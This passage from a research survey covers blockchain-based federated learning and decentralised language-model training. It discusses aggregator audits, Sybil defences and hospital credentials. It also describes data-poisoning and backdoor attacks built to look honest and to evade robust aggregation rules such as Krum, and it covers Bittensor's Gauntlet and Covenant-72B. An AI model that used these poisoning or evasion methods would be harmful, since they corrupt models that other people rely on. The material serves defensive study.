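PoCQ's checks do not cover the final average. After the vote, a lottery weighted by reputation chooses a leader to produce the next block. The block lists the accepted clients but contains neither the new global model nor its hash, and Abed and colleagues do not describe how other nodes would check the average. Digregorio and colleagues point out a similar gap in an earlier design, in which participants elect a central node but cannot verify its work.

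*TrustChain* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) addresses aggregators that turn malicious after being selected. The system scores each candidate by how closely the direction of its recent updates matches that of the global models that followed, giving more weight to recent rounds. The highest scorer becomes the aggregator. An attacker can earn a high score by behaving well before selection, so a smart contract also audits the model that the aggregator submits.

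The audit measures the statistical dependence between the submitted model and the median of the clients' updates. A low value suggests that the model did not come from those updates. The contract rejects the model if the value falls below

$$\tau = \min(h) - 0.5\,\sigma$$

where $h$ is the set of values from recent rounds and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A rejected aggregator cannot serve again for several rounds, and the selection starts over.

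Hallaji and colleagues ran tests on three image datasets with 100 clients, 5% to 20% of them malicious, for 1,000 rounds. A malicious aggregator could bypass the trimmed mean and publish a poisoned model directly. Without the audit, this severely reduced accuracy. With the audit, accuracy was slightly lower than with an honest aggregator, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The tests assumed that the first 50 rounds were free of attacks, so the contract had honest values for calculating its threshold. An attacker might later lower the threshold gradually, since every accepted value becomes part of the next calculation. Hallaji and colleagues did not test backdoors, which can require only a small change to the model. The contract already reads all the updates to find their median, so recomputing the trimmed mean exactly would probably be a stronger check. TrustChain is also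 a permissioned system, in which an authentication server controls who can join.

Cryptographic proofs can replace this statistical audit. *zkFL-Health* (2025) considers aggregators that drop, alter or invent updates, or send different results to different participants. Its smart contract rejects any combined model that lacks a valid proof of correct aggregation. The proofs can also confirm that each update's norm lies within an allowed range, but they do not show that the update came from honest data. The system relies on identity checks to stop Sybils.

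In the single-aggregator system of Lesaignoux and colleagues, clients publish signed commitments on a record that nobody can edit, such as a blockchain. The aggregator must include every valid commitment from the round in its proof, so it cannot omit a client undetected. The filter still relies on at most half of the clients being malicious. The signatures also require either a system that certifies clients' keys or a manager who issues anonymous ones, and whoever certifies or issues the keys decides who counts as a client.

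### Making influence expensive

An attacker can easily create accounts, and a removed PoCQ node could return under a new key unless something limits new identities. Stake, as used in Biscotti, is one such limit because an attacker gains nothing by splitting it among many accounts.

*DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses stake to protect the validators of a system for adapting large pretrained models. The person who wants the model pays workers to train it and validators to check and combine the updates. Validators work on randomly selected parts of this task. If their results for one part conflict, a committee chosen by stake decides which is correct.

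The security proofs assume that honest validators hold more than two thirds of the stake. Each validator must deposit between a fixed minimum and 1.5 times that minimum. Attackers with less than a third of the stake can control the most accounts by depositing the minimum in each one, while the average deposit is at most 1.5 times as large. Their share of the accounts is therefore less than

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1.5 = \frac{1}{2}$$

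and honest validators remain a majority by number as well. But nothing guarantees the original two-thirds share. Attackers can exceed one third of the total by depositing more than half as much as all the honest validators combined.

Several rules make it harder to gain influence and then misuse it. A new validator normally has to wait two rounds before its stake counts. Validators commit to their results before revealing them, and each commitment includes the validator's address, so copying another validator's commitment doesn't work. DICE also locks deposits and earnings until validators have done further work. If a validator's result contradicts the committee's, DICE burns part of that validator's deposit.

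The target in the proofs is a chance of a false result below one in a trillion, which requires large committees. The suggested formula gives an expected 1,360 votes per committee, even if each committee is elected only once. A validator can hold several votes. In a network of 100 validators with equal stakes, each would expect about 14, so nearly all of them would sit on every committee.

Lin and colleagues prove that the accepted result follows the protocol, but they do not prove that the updates in it are harmless. Those updates must pass a test on data supplied by the requester, who also sets the initial acceptance threshold and decides whether to restart after a failure. This makes the requester a new central authority, and Lin and colleagues assume in their proofs that it is honest because it wants a good model. Only validators have to make deposits, so the deposits do not stop one attacker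 from posing as many workers.

### Credentials for hospitals

Hospitals already have licences, so a group of them can check identities instead of requiring deposits. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested this approach against Sybil attacks. A trusted issuer, such as a licensing board, checks each hospital and authorises its blockchain address. In every round, the hospital sends its update to an aggregator and records the update's hash on the ledger. A smart contract accepts hashes only from authorised addresses, and the aggregator ignores any update without a matching hash.

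Tertulino and colleagues took 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of real patient records, and divided them unevenly among ten simulated hospitals. The hospitals trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital. Between 2 and 15 Sybils (fake participants) joined from round 10 of 50, making up 17% to 60% of all participants. The researchers measured the result by AUROC.

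When the Sybils sent identical random numbers, two reduced the AUROC of plain averaging to 0.826 and five reduced it to 0.568. Taking the median instead gave 0.892 with five Sybils but only 0.500 with ten. FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients with similar update histories, kept AUROC at 0.888 even when Sybils made up 60% of participants. It failed when each Sybil added its own noise. The Sybils' updates were then less alike than those of the honest hospitals, and five of them eventually received all the weight, which reduced AUROC to 0.464.

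In another test, the Sybils trained on real records with reversed labels, so their updates were much more like honest ones:

| Defence | Five Sybils (33%) | Ten Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check with plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The contract rejected all 15,785 hashes that Sybils submitted during training, and the model performed as it did without an attack. The design bars submissions from anyone without credentials, which the Sybils lacked, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software enforces this rule.

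Credentials did not help against real hospitals that poisoned their own updates. When the largest hospital reversed its labels, plain averaging with the identity check scored 0.746 on average, and one of the three runs ended at 0.480. When the two largest hospitals reversed theirs, the average was 0.411. One hospital in ten is far below any usual limit on the share of hostile computers, but averaging gives more weight to hospitals with more data, and the largest hospital had 19% of all admissions in one of the random divisions.

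Using the median after the identity check raised these scores to 0.894 and 0.893. The same combination scored 0.893 against 5, 10 and 15 Sybils that sent identical random numbers. The check kept Sybils from becoming a majority, so the median could handle the few hostile hospitals that had valid credentials. Tertulino and colleagues did not test hospitals that conspired in subtler attacks or exaggerated the size of their datasets.

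On a local test network, recording a hash took about 50 milliseconds, or 1% of the time a hospital spent training. A round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on Ethereum's main network at the prices the researchers assumed, and about $0.14 on a rollup, which processes transactions separately and posts compressed data to the main network.

The design still has two central authorities, the issuer and a single aggregator. If the issuer approves fictitious hospitals, Sybils can get in, although members can see on the ledger which addresses the issuer authorised. Tertulino and colleagues assume that the aggregator is honest. They acknowledge that the issuer could instead sign ordinary digital certificates, which the aggregator could check to exclude Sybils just as well, with almost no overhead. The ledger is useful mainly if the hospitals do not trust the aggregator's operator to enforce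 the membership rules, because it lets them check which updates were admitted. They would still need a way to verify that the aggregator used exactly those updates.

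## Poisoned updates that look honest

Credentials keep fake hospitals out, and published figures expose some validators who lie. Neither measure stops a genuine member from training on false records and sending an update whose values are close to the honest ones. The update has a valid signature and may barely change the model's measured accuracy. Other members can't check the records because federated learning keeps them private.

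### What a ledger can establish

Nodes can check a payment completely because the ledger holds all the information they need. If an account with five coins tries to spend eight, every node can detect the shortfall. A smart contract that depends on an outside fact, such as the price of wheat, must get it from an oracle, a service that reports such facts to the chain. If the oracle reports a false price, the nodes still execute the contract correctly using that price and preserve the result. Developers call this the oracle problem.

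A common remedy for unreliable oracles is to consult several independent ones, which works for data that many people can observe, such as a market price. In federated learning, each client is the only oracle for its own data. Suppose a hospital labels 500 scans of diseased lungs as healthy and trains on them. Other participants can use the ledger to verify that the hospital signed the resulting update, when it signed, and whether the update was later altered. But they can't check whether the lungs were healthy, because the records they would need never leave the hospital.

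The hospital could publish a hash of its dataset before training to prevent it from swapping the data afterwards. An auditor could then compare the records with the hash, which might deter some fraud. But the audit would disclose the records, and the auditor would still need independent evidence of the correct diagnoses. Data with correct labels can also be poisoned. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker subtly changes the examples but leaves their labels alone. They consider this kind of attack unfeasible when clients' data are non-IID.

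### Attesting to the training program

Hardware can provide evidence of which program produced an update. In remote attestation, a protected part of a device's processor measures the running software and signs a report that a remote party can check. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to local training with a system called Sentinel.

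The training organiser adds monitoring code to the program that clients run. In each round, the server sends every client the global model and a fresh random number. While the client trains, a recorder in the protected area logs the order of the program's steps and tracks important variables, including the learning rate, the loaded dataset, the gradients and the weights. The device signs this log together with the update and the random number, so the client can't reuse an old report. The server accepts the update only if the program followed the expected path and changed each variable in a permitted way. For example, only the optimiser, the part of the program that applies gradients, may change the weights.

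Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients and tested attacks that either diverted the program to a malicious optimiser or replaced the honest update in memory. Sentinel reduced the backdoor attacks' success rate to zero in all eight tests. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, monitoring lengthened training by 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server needed at most about six milliseconds to check a report.

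These attacks came from intruders who had hijacked the client's software, and Sentinel checks for that kind of interference. But a dishonest owner could change the labels before the program loads them. The recorder would then show that the program had read the dataset, left it unchanged and trained on it correctly. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that Sentinel does not directly defend against physical attacks, including those on a device's sensors.

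A cryptographic proof of training could remove the need to trust the processor's manufacturer, but it would leave the same gap. Such a proof would show that a client knows a dataset $D$ for which

$$u = \mathrm{Train}(w_t, D) - w_t \quad \text{and} \quad H(D) = h$$

where $u$ is the update, $w_t$ is the current global model, $\mathrm{Train}$ is the agreed training program and $h$ is the hash that the client published beforehand. Both equations can hold when every label in $D$ is false.

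Attestation and proofs would still be useful because they would rule out model replacement and limit dishonest owners to data poisoning. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging that attackers who edited updates, even with a tenth as many clients, did more damage than attackers who used false data.

### Attacks within the normal spread

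In the earlier example with ten clients, the attacker sent −5, which was easy to spot. Had it sent 0.06, the same as the lowest honest client, no rule could have distinguished the two, and the mean would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.096. One change this small does little harm, but real models have millions of parameters and train for many rounds. If honest updates vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, a typical one lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from their mean. A poisoned update that is off by less than $\sigma$ in every parameter therefore lies closer to the mean than most honest updates. Honest deviations largely cancel out because they point in different directions, but colluding attackers can all push the same way in every round.

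Shejwalkar and colleagues trace how researchers developed poisoned updates that look honest. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch and colleagues used the average and spread of honest updates to choose a change small enough to pass robust aggregation rules. Attackers can estimate both from the genuine data on the devices they control. Fang and colleagues (2020) tailored poisoned updates to a particular aggregation rule, pushing parameters in the opposite direction from honest training. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) searched for the most harmful update that would still pass the aggregation rule and adapted the attack's direction to the dataset.

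A blockchain can make it easier to plan poisoned updates that look honest. A smart contract's aggregation rule is usually public, and designs such as BlockFL also make all past updates public. Even with commitments like those in PoCQ, an attacker can learn from earlier rounds how much updates usually vary.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent attacks, in which some attackers limit the distance, direction and size of their updates all at once and others change only the few parameters that matter most. Attackers may also alternate between honest and poisoned rounds to earn trust, so the number of poisoned updates keeps changing. A filter that always removes the same number of updates will then discard honest ones when few are poisoned and accept poisoned ones when many are. Similarly, a clustering filter that always splits the updates into two groups will reject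 honest clients in a round without an attack. Coordinated attackers may also form a tighter group than honest clients with varied data.

EnCAgg avoids this problem by using a few clients that the server already knows to be honest. It reduces each update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates differ most, and uses the distances between the known honest clients' updates to decide how close two updates must be to be grouped together. A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, so that scattered honest updates can join it in a second round of clustering. Zhang and colleagues report that EnCAgg outperformed earlier defences with both few and many attackers. But someone has to vouch for at least two clients, and if one of them later turns malicious, the reference becomes misleading.

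### Attacks and defences compared

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison. It tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data and two training methods, for 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round.

The table shows some of the MNIST results for a method in which clients take one gradient step per round. The accuracy figures are averages over eight attacks that alter updates. The success rates show how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, averaged over seven attacks that use false data, most of them backdoors. Norm bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a set size. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small trusted dataset.

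| Rule | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID | Attack success, IID | Attack success, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 11.7% | 39.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 11.8% | 44.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 58.4% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 21.1% | 39.3% |
| Norm bounding | 82.6% | 61.8% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

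Without attacks, average accuracy was 96.9% on IID data and 93.7% on non-IID data. Under attack, every rule in the table was less accurate on non-IID data than on IID data, and targeted attacks succeeded far more often against Krum and Multi-Krum. FLTrust held up best because it has an outside reference, a trusted dataset, but everyone must trust the dataset's owner. On a blockchain, this dataset would raise the same questions as a shared test set.

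Sophisticated attacks did not always do more harm than crude ones. On CIFAR-10, random noise reduced accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3% on average across the defences, about as much as the attack by Fang and colleagues (50.5%). The 2019 attack by Baruch and colleagues reduced it only to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the formula in the original paper gave too small a change for this task, so an attacker would have to tune it by hand. They also point out that an attacker who is too careful to avoid detection can do less harm. Some of the defences in these averages are weak against large errors, which helps the crude attacks.

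Attackers who know the aggregation rule can do much better. In the Sentinel experiments, one backdoor attack designed to evade Krum succeeded on 97.8% of images containing the trigger when the server used Krum, and on 8.4% when it used plain averaging. Krum keeps a single update, so an attacker whose update is chosen controls the result for that round. García-Márquez and colleagues found that Krum blocked backdoors, but the attacks they tested were not designed to evade it.

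### Two unusual hospitals or two attackers

Suppose ten hospitals each report one number, and we want the mean of the honest reports. Eight report 0 and two report 10. If all ten are honest and two have unusual patients, the correct answer is 2. If those two are attackers, the correct answer is 0. The reports are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the reports can distinguish them. Any single answer is therefore wrong by at least 1 in one of the cases.

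The correct answer is the median, 0, if the two hospitals are attackers, and the mean, 2, if they are honest. Choosing the wrong one gives an error of 2. An answer of 1 is wrong by 1 in either case, and no rule can guarantee a smaller error. If a thousand nodes compute the median, they will all get 0, but their agreement doesn't show whether the two hospitals are honest.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that this limit applies to training in general. Let $\delta$ be the share of clients that may be attackers, $G$ the set of honest clients, $f_i(x)$ the loss of a model $x$ on client $i$'s data, and $f(x)$ the average loss over the honest clients. The number $\zeta^2$ limits how much the honest clients' gradients differ:

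$$\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} \lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2 \quad \text{for every } x$$

For any training algorithm, there are then clients' data for which the final model $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\hat{x}) \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\delta \zeta^2}{4}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any random choices the algorithm makes. The gradient is zero at the best possible model, so the left-hand side measures how far the algorithm has fallen short.

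The hospitals fit this formula if hospital $i$, which reports $a_i$, has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - a_i)^2$. The gradient of the average loss is then the answer $x$ minus the correct mean. In this example $\delta = 0.2$, and the construction in the proof uses $\zeta^2 = 20$, which is above the variance of 16 when all ten hospitals are honest. The bound is $0.2 \times 20 / 4 = 1$, which matches the squared error above.

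More rounds or computing power cannot lower this bound. It is proportional to the share of attackers and to the square of the differences between honest clients' gradients, so it is zero if there are no attackers or if all honest clients have the same gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error approaches a constant multiple of the bound, so in general there is little room for improvement.

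Better results are possible if the model can fit every client's data at once, as a sufficiently large one may. The honest clients' gradients then all shrink to zero during training, which makes attackers easier to spot. For this case, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the best model if the share of attackers is small enough. But no model can fit the data of two hospitals that give different diagnoses for identical scans. The proof also concerns average loss on honest data, which a backdoor doesn't have to increase.

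### When robust rules leave out honest clients

The hospital example also shows that robust rules can lower accuracy when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients whose data were non-IID, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but Krum reached only 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The models trained with these two rules had learned mainly the most common digits and ignored the rest.

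Attackers can exploit this by copying the same honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a mimic attack. The copied update is genuine, so examining it reveals nothing wrong. With 25 clients, five of them attackers, accuracy on non-IID data fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, while plain averaging still reached 92.7%. PoCQ would catch exact copies but not slightly altered ones.

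Karimireddy and colleagues propose a simple improvement called bucketing. The aggregator randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance between honest inputs, but one attacker can corrupt a whole group, so the share of poisoned inputs may double. Under the mimic attack, groups of two raised accuracy to 53.2% with Krum and 78.6% with the median. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can move the result from a starting estimate, reached 91.5% even without bucketing.

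### Hiding updates and inspecting them

All these filters need information about individual updates, which privacy techniques are meant to conceal. In Biscotti, Multi-Krum stopped working once the masking noise was strong enough. Encryption adds no noise to the final result, but the system must still calculate how similar the encrypted updates are without revealing anything else.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious flaw in ShieldFL, a system that uses two servers to detect poison in encrypted updates. Clients encrypt their updates, and each server holds half of the decryption key. The servers look for poison by measuring the cosine similarity between each update and a reference, such as the previous round's global update. The first server adds random noise to the update and the reference before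 the second server decrypts them. The flaw is that it adds the same noise to both.

Suppose one parameter is 0.07 in a client's update and 0.10 in the previous global update, and the noise is 5.00. The second server receives 5.07 and 5.10. It can subtract the two to find that the client's value is 0.03 below the global one. Every client has the global update, so the server can work out the 0.07 if just one client shares that update with it. It can do the same for every parameter in every client's update. Using different noise for the two values would prevent this, but then the servers could not recover the correct similarity.

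Wu and colleagues note that earlier work found privacy leaks in two similar systems, PEFL and LSFL. Their design multiplies the updates while they are encrypted and adds noise only to the results. The second server therefore never sees two inputs with the same mask, and each similarity test takes two exchanges between the servers instead of four.

This design hides honest clients' updates from either server as long as the two do not collude. A malicious server could still falsify the calculation, and Wu and colleagues leave preventing that to future work. A separate key centre also generates the complete secret key before splitting it, so anyone who compromised the centre at that stage could decrypt every update. Even a perfectly private similarity test would accept a poisoned update that lies within the normal spread.

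The conflict remains when a blockchain replaces the two servers. Wu and colleagues point out that encrypting the data on a ledger increases the storage needed by systems that already process few transactions.

### How serious poisoning is in practice

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that much of this research exaggerates the danger. Studies of attacks often assume that at least 20% of clients are malicious. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who only supply false data, and 0.01% for those who break into devices and alter updates. At their estimate of about $25 per device, buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes to the app, and could probably make more money by stealing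 passwords.

The experiments used up to 34,000 clients and attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 clients and plain averaging, accuracy was 86.6% without an attack. It fell to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients used false data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% altered their updates. With robust rules, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most tests, even when 1% of clients were malicious. At these levels, norm bounding protected the model about as well as more complicated rules, with far less computation than Multi-Krum.

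Much of this resistance comes from random selection. The server chose 25 of the 1,000 clients in each round, so one malicious client would take part in only 2.5% of rounds. Data poisoning had little effect on CIFAR-10, even under plain averaging, when clients could use only a realistic amount of false data.

The result for altered updates under plain averaging is less reassuring than it looks. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the best accuracy the model reached in any round. They acknowledge that a single extreme update can prevent all further learning. A share of 0.01% is less than one client in 1,000, so the simulation presumably introduced attackers at that average rate. The first attacker would then appear after about 400 of the 1,000 rounds, when the model might already be quite accurate. An operator that tested and saved every version could go back to a good one, but an operator that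 simply released the last version might release a ruined model.

The study also leaves out backdoors, though its appendix notes that simple label flipping can plant one despite advanced defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a word predictor using eight attackers, about 0.01% of participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues also explain why small losses of accuracy matter. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, while a competitor benefits from the difference.

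Their estimates also assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts. Google can check that a phone is genuine, but an open blockchain may let anyone who pays a deposit create a client. An attacker with enough money could then control far more than 0.1% of the clients.

Blockchain systems for hospitals and banks have few members, and most or all of them may take part in every round, so random selection offers little protection. For such groups, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks in which the institutions' customers or patients supply false data, and these had no effect even with plain averaging. They argue that altered updates are unlikely because the institutions are bound by contracts and professionals maintain their software. This judgement about incentives also weakens the case for a blockchain, since the same contracts could bind whoever runs a central server.

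Later experiments with small groups gave mixed results. In tests by Abed and colleagues, plain averaging did best under two informed attacks, even with 20% of clients malicious. But Tertulino and colleagues found that a single large hospital with reversed labels was enough to damage it.

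## Blockchain-coordinated training in practice

Nearly all the attacks described so far were simulated, often on a single computer. A few projects have gone further, using a blockchain to train models on hospital data or to let strangers train a language model together over the internet. Their published results cover ordinary operation much more than attacks.

### Swarm Learning and hospital data

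The best-known medical system is Swarm Learning, which Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues developed with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and described in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (2021). Hospitals join a permissioned blockchain through a smart contract, download the model and train it on their own records. The members elect a leader, which merges their parameters before the next round. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* points out that the leader is still a central server, although the role passes from member to member.

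Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues trained models to recognise leukaemia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung disorders. They used more than 95,000 chest X-rays and measurements of the activity of thousands of genes in more than 16,400 blood samples from 127 clinical studies. They divided the data unevenly among 3 to 32 nodes, for example by giving one node few patients with the disease or by keeping each study's samples together. The shared model outperformed the models that single nodes trained alone, and in the leukaemia tests it came close to or equalled a model trained on all the data in one place.

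The experiments used real patient data on a simulated network. Every node was a software container on one of two HPE servers, even in a test with data from six European medical centres. The experiments therefore show that the method can learn from realistically divided data, but not that it can run across separate hospital networks. Real collaborations also face legal obstacles that a simulation avoids, such as the privacy ruling that preceded the end of the Swedish heart-failure pilot.

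Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues write that the blockchain provides "robust measures against dishonest participants", but they report no test with a malicious member. The main protection is that only authorised members can take part, which does not stop a genuine hospital from training on false labels. The leader can merge parameters by taking their median, but the experiments used the mean or a weighted mean. A dishonest leader would also be a danger because the other members receive the merged model from it.

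Later medical studies have applied Swarm Learning to new problems. *SwarmMAP* uses it to label cell types in genetic data from single cells, a task that experts still do mainly by hand. In *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*, Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues (2026) examine how much a network gains when another clinical centre joins, and note that no earlier study had measured this. A hospital network would need such a measure to decide which centres to admit. Both are research studies, so they do not show that hospitals use Swarm Learning in routine care.

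### Gauntlet and the first open run

Some language model projects are a harder test of open participation, because they let anyone with suitable hardware contribute and pay those who do. Unlike in federated learning proper, participants train on public text instead of private records.

Bittensor is a public blockchain that pays for AI work in its own currency, TAO. It consists of subnets, each with its own task. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) puts the currency's total market value at about $2.12 billion, so participants can gain real money by cheating. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Templar AI used Bittensor to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Templar's scoring system, Gauntlet, determines whose updates enter the model and how much each participant, or peer, earns.

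In each round, every peer trains on text that the system assigns to it and uploads a compressed update to its own cloud storage. A validator then picks five peers at random and measures how much each update $u$ reduces the model's loss on a sample of text $D$:

$$\mathrm{LossScore}(u, D) = L(w, D) - L(w + \beta u, D)$$

Here $w$ is the current model, $L$ is its loss and $\beta$ is a small step size. The scores vary greatly from round to round, even when a peer's behavior doesn't change. Gauntlet therefore uses only the ranking of the five peers and feeds it into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

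A peer could earn a good rating without any training by copying someone else's update. To prevent this, the validator calculates the score twice, on the text $D_{\text{own}}$ that it assigned to the peer and on random text $D_{\text{rand}}$, and updates a running average $\mu$:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma \mu + (1-\gamma)\, \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\mathrm{LossScore}(u, D_{\text{own}}) - \mathrm{LossScore}(u, D_{\text{rand}})\bigr)$$

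where $\gamma$ controls how slowly the average changes. An update should help most on the text behind it. If an honest peer's update does better on its own text in 80% of tests, $\mu$ approaches $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A copied update has no special connection to the copier's text, so it does better about half the time and $\mu$ stays near zero. The peer's final score is its rating multiplied by $\mu$.

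The validator also runs checks that need less computation on more of the peers. It looks for late, missing or badly formatted updates, and compares a few of each peer's parameters with its own to detect an outdated model. Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to 24% of its original value. Payments rise with the square of a peer's score above the lowest score, which is meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many identities. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, one peer with ten processors would earn 100 units, while ten peers with one processor each would earn 10 in total.

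The 15 highest-scoring peers contribute equally to the next model. As in BlockFL, every peer downloads their updates and combines them itself, so no single machine computes the model for everyone. But the validator with the largest stake supplies the list of those 15 peers and the saved models from which newcomers start. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and suggest that later versions could decentralise it. Until then, that validator could give everyone the wrong list if it were dishonest or compromised. The system also depends on the cloud companies that store the updates.

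Training lasted 20,000 rounds. The finished model and one that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Their scores on two other tests differed by half a percentage point or less. The comparison is not exact, because peers could process as much text as they liked.

The evidence about cheating is weaker. Lidin and colleagues scale all updates to the same size before averaging them, and report that this greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers, but do not say how many such peers there were. Their controlled simulations tested a peer that processed twice as much text and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but no deliberate attacker. They acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious behaviour, and that a harmful update can enter the model before the sender's score falls.

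### Covenant-72B

The same team, now called Covenant AI, used Gauntlet for a model 60 times as large. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone could join without approval, but Covenant AI expected each peer to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which excludes most individuals.

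At this size, peers can download one another's updates only in a heavily compressed form. From each block of 4,096 parameters, a peer sends the 64 largest changes, using 12 bits for each position and 2 bits for each value. An uncompressed parameter takes 32 bits, so the saving is a factor of

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (12 + 2)} \approx 146$$

As in BlockDFL, the peer adds whatever it leaves out of one update to the next. Lidin and colleagues report that peers trained for 20 minutes per round and spent another 70 seconds communicating, with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second. These figures are inconsistent, because a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits and would take well over two minutes to upload at that speed. The connections may have been faster than stated.

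An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. The difference of 7.5 doesn't measure cheating, because Gauntlet accepted at most 20 updates per round and would have excluded an average of at least 4.4 even if every update had been perfect. Lidin and colleagues attribute other exclusions to failed checks or poor quality, including suspected copying, but do not give a number for each cause. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run, with new peers replacing those that left, which shows that training can survive constant changes in membership.

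Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* says the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned in 2026.

Covenant AI kept several of the server operator's usual jobs. The team chose the model and the text, prepared the text for the peers, and changed the learning-rate schedule during training, once because too few peers took part and once because progress had slowed. All updates passed through storage from one company, Cloudflare. A validator still chose the contributors and announced them to the network.

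### Who controls the chain

In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people manage the shared account that authorises network upgrades. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controls all three votes. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets and selling tokens to pressure the company.

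Steeves, who also co-wrote the first Gauntlet paper, denied having the power to suspend payments. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his holdings in the subnets, as any owner could, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He did not answer the allegation about the upgrade account. It is unclear from the public evidence who is right, but a group of three is small enough to be a weak point in a network with thousands of users, whether or not one member dominates the group. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours of the announcement. Participants who earn TAO for honest work depend on that price, so a dispute between two companies can weaken the incentive that Gauntlet relies on.

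Training on the same subnet resumed in June under a different method, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which documents a model from a project led by Steeves. Miners no longer combined updates. Each took the current best model, tried to improve it in any way, and submitted the whole model as a challenger. An evaluator ran both models on the same passages and calculated how much the challenger lowered the loss on each. The challenger won only if a statistical lower bound on its average improvement exceeded a set threshold. Between June 2 and August 10, 2026, challengers won 203 of 2,163 contests. The best resulting model, with only 8.6 billion parameters, averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

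This competition improves on some of the accuracy contests among blockchain miners. The evaluator chooses passages using the hash of the block that contains the submission, so a miner can't train on those passages specifically. The statistical test also makes a lucky win unlikely. But a winning miner supplies every parameter of the next model, so no other updates dilute a backdoor. Gauntlet, by contrast, limits a peer to a small share of each round's average.

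### Psyche

Nous Research, another developer of open language models, built its Psyche network on the Solana blockchain. According to the company's *Democratizing AI*, a smart contract keeps the list of participants, provides the random numbers used to assign text to them, and moves the training from one stage to the next. The participants exchange updates directly, and each applies them to its own copy of the model.

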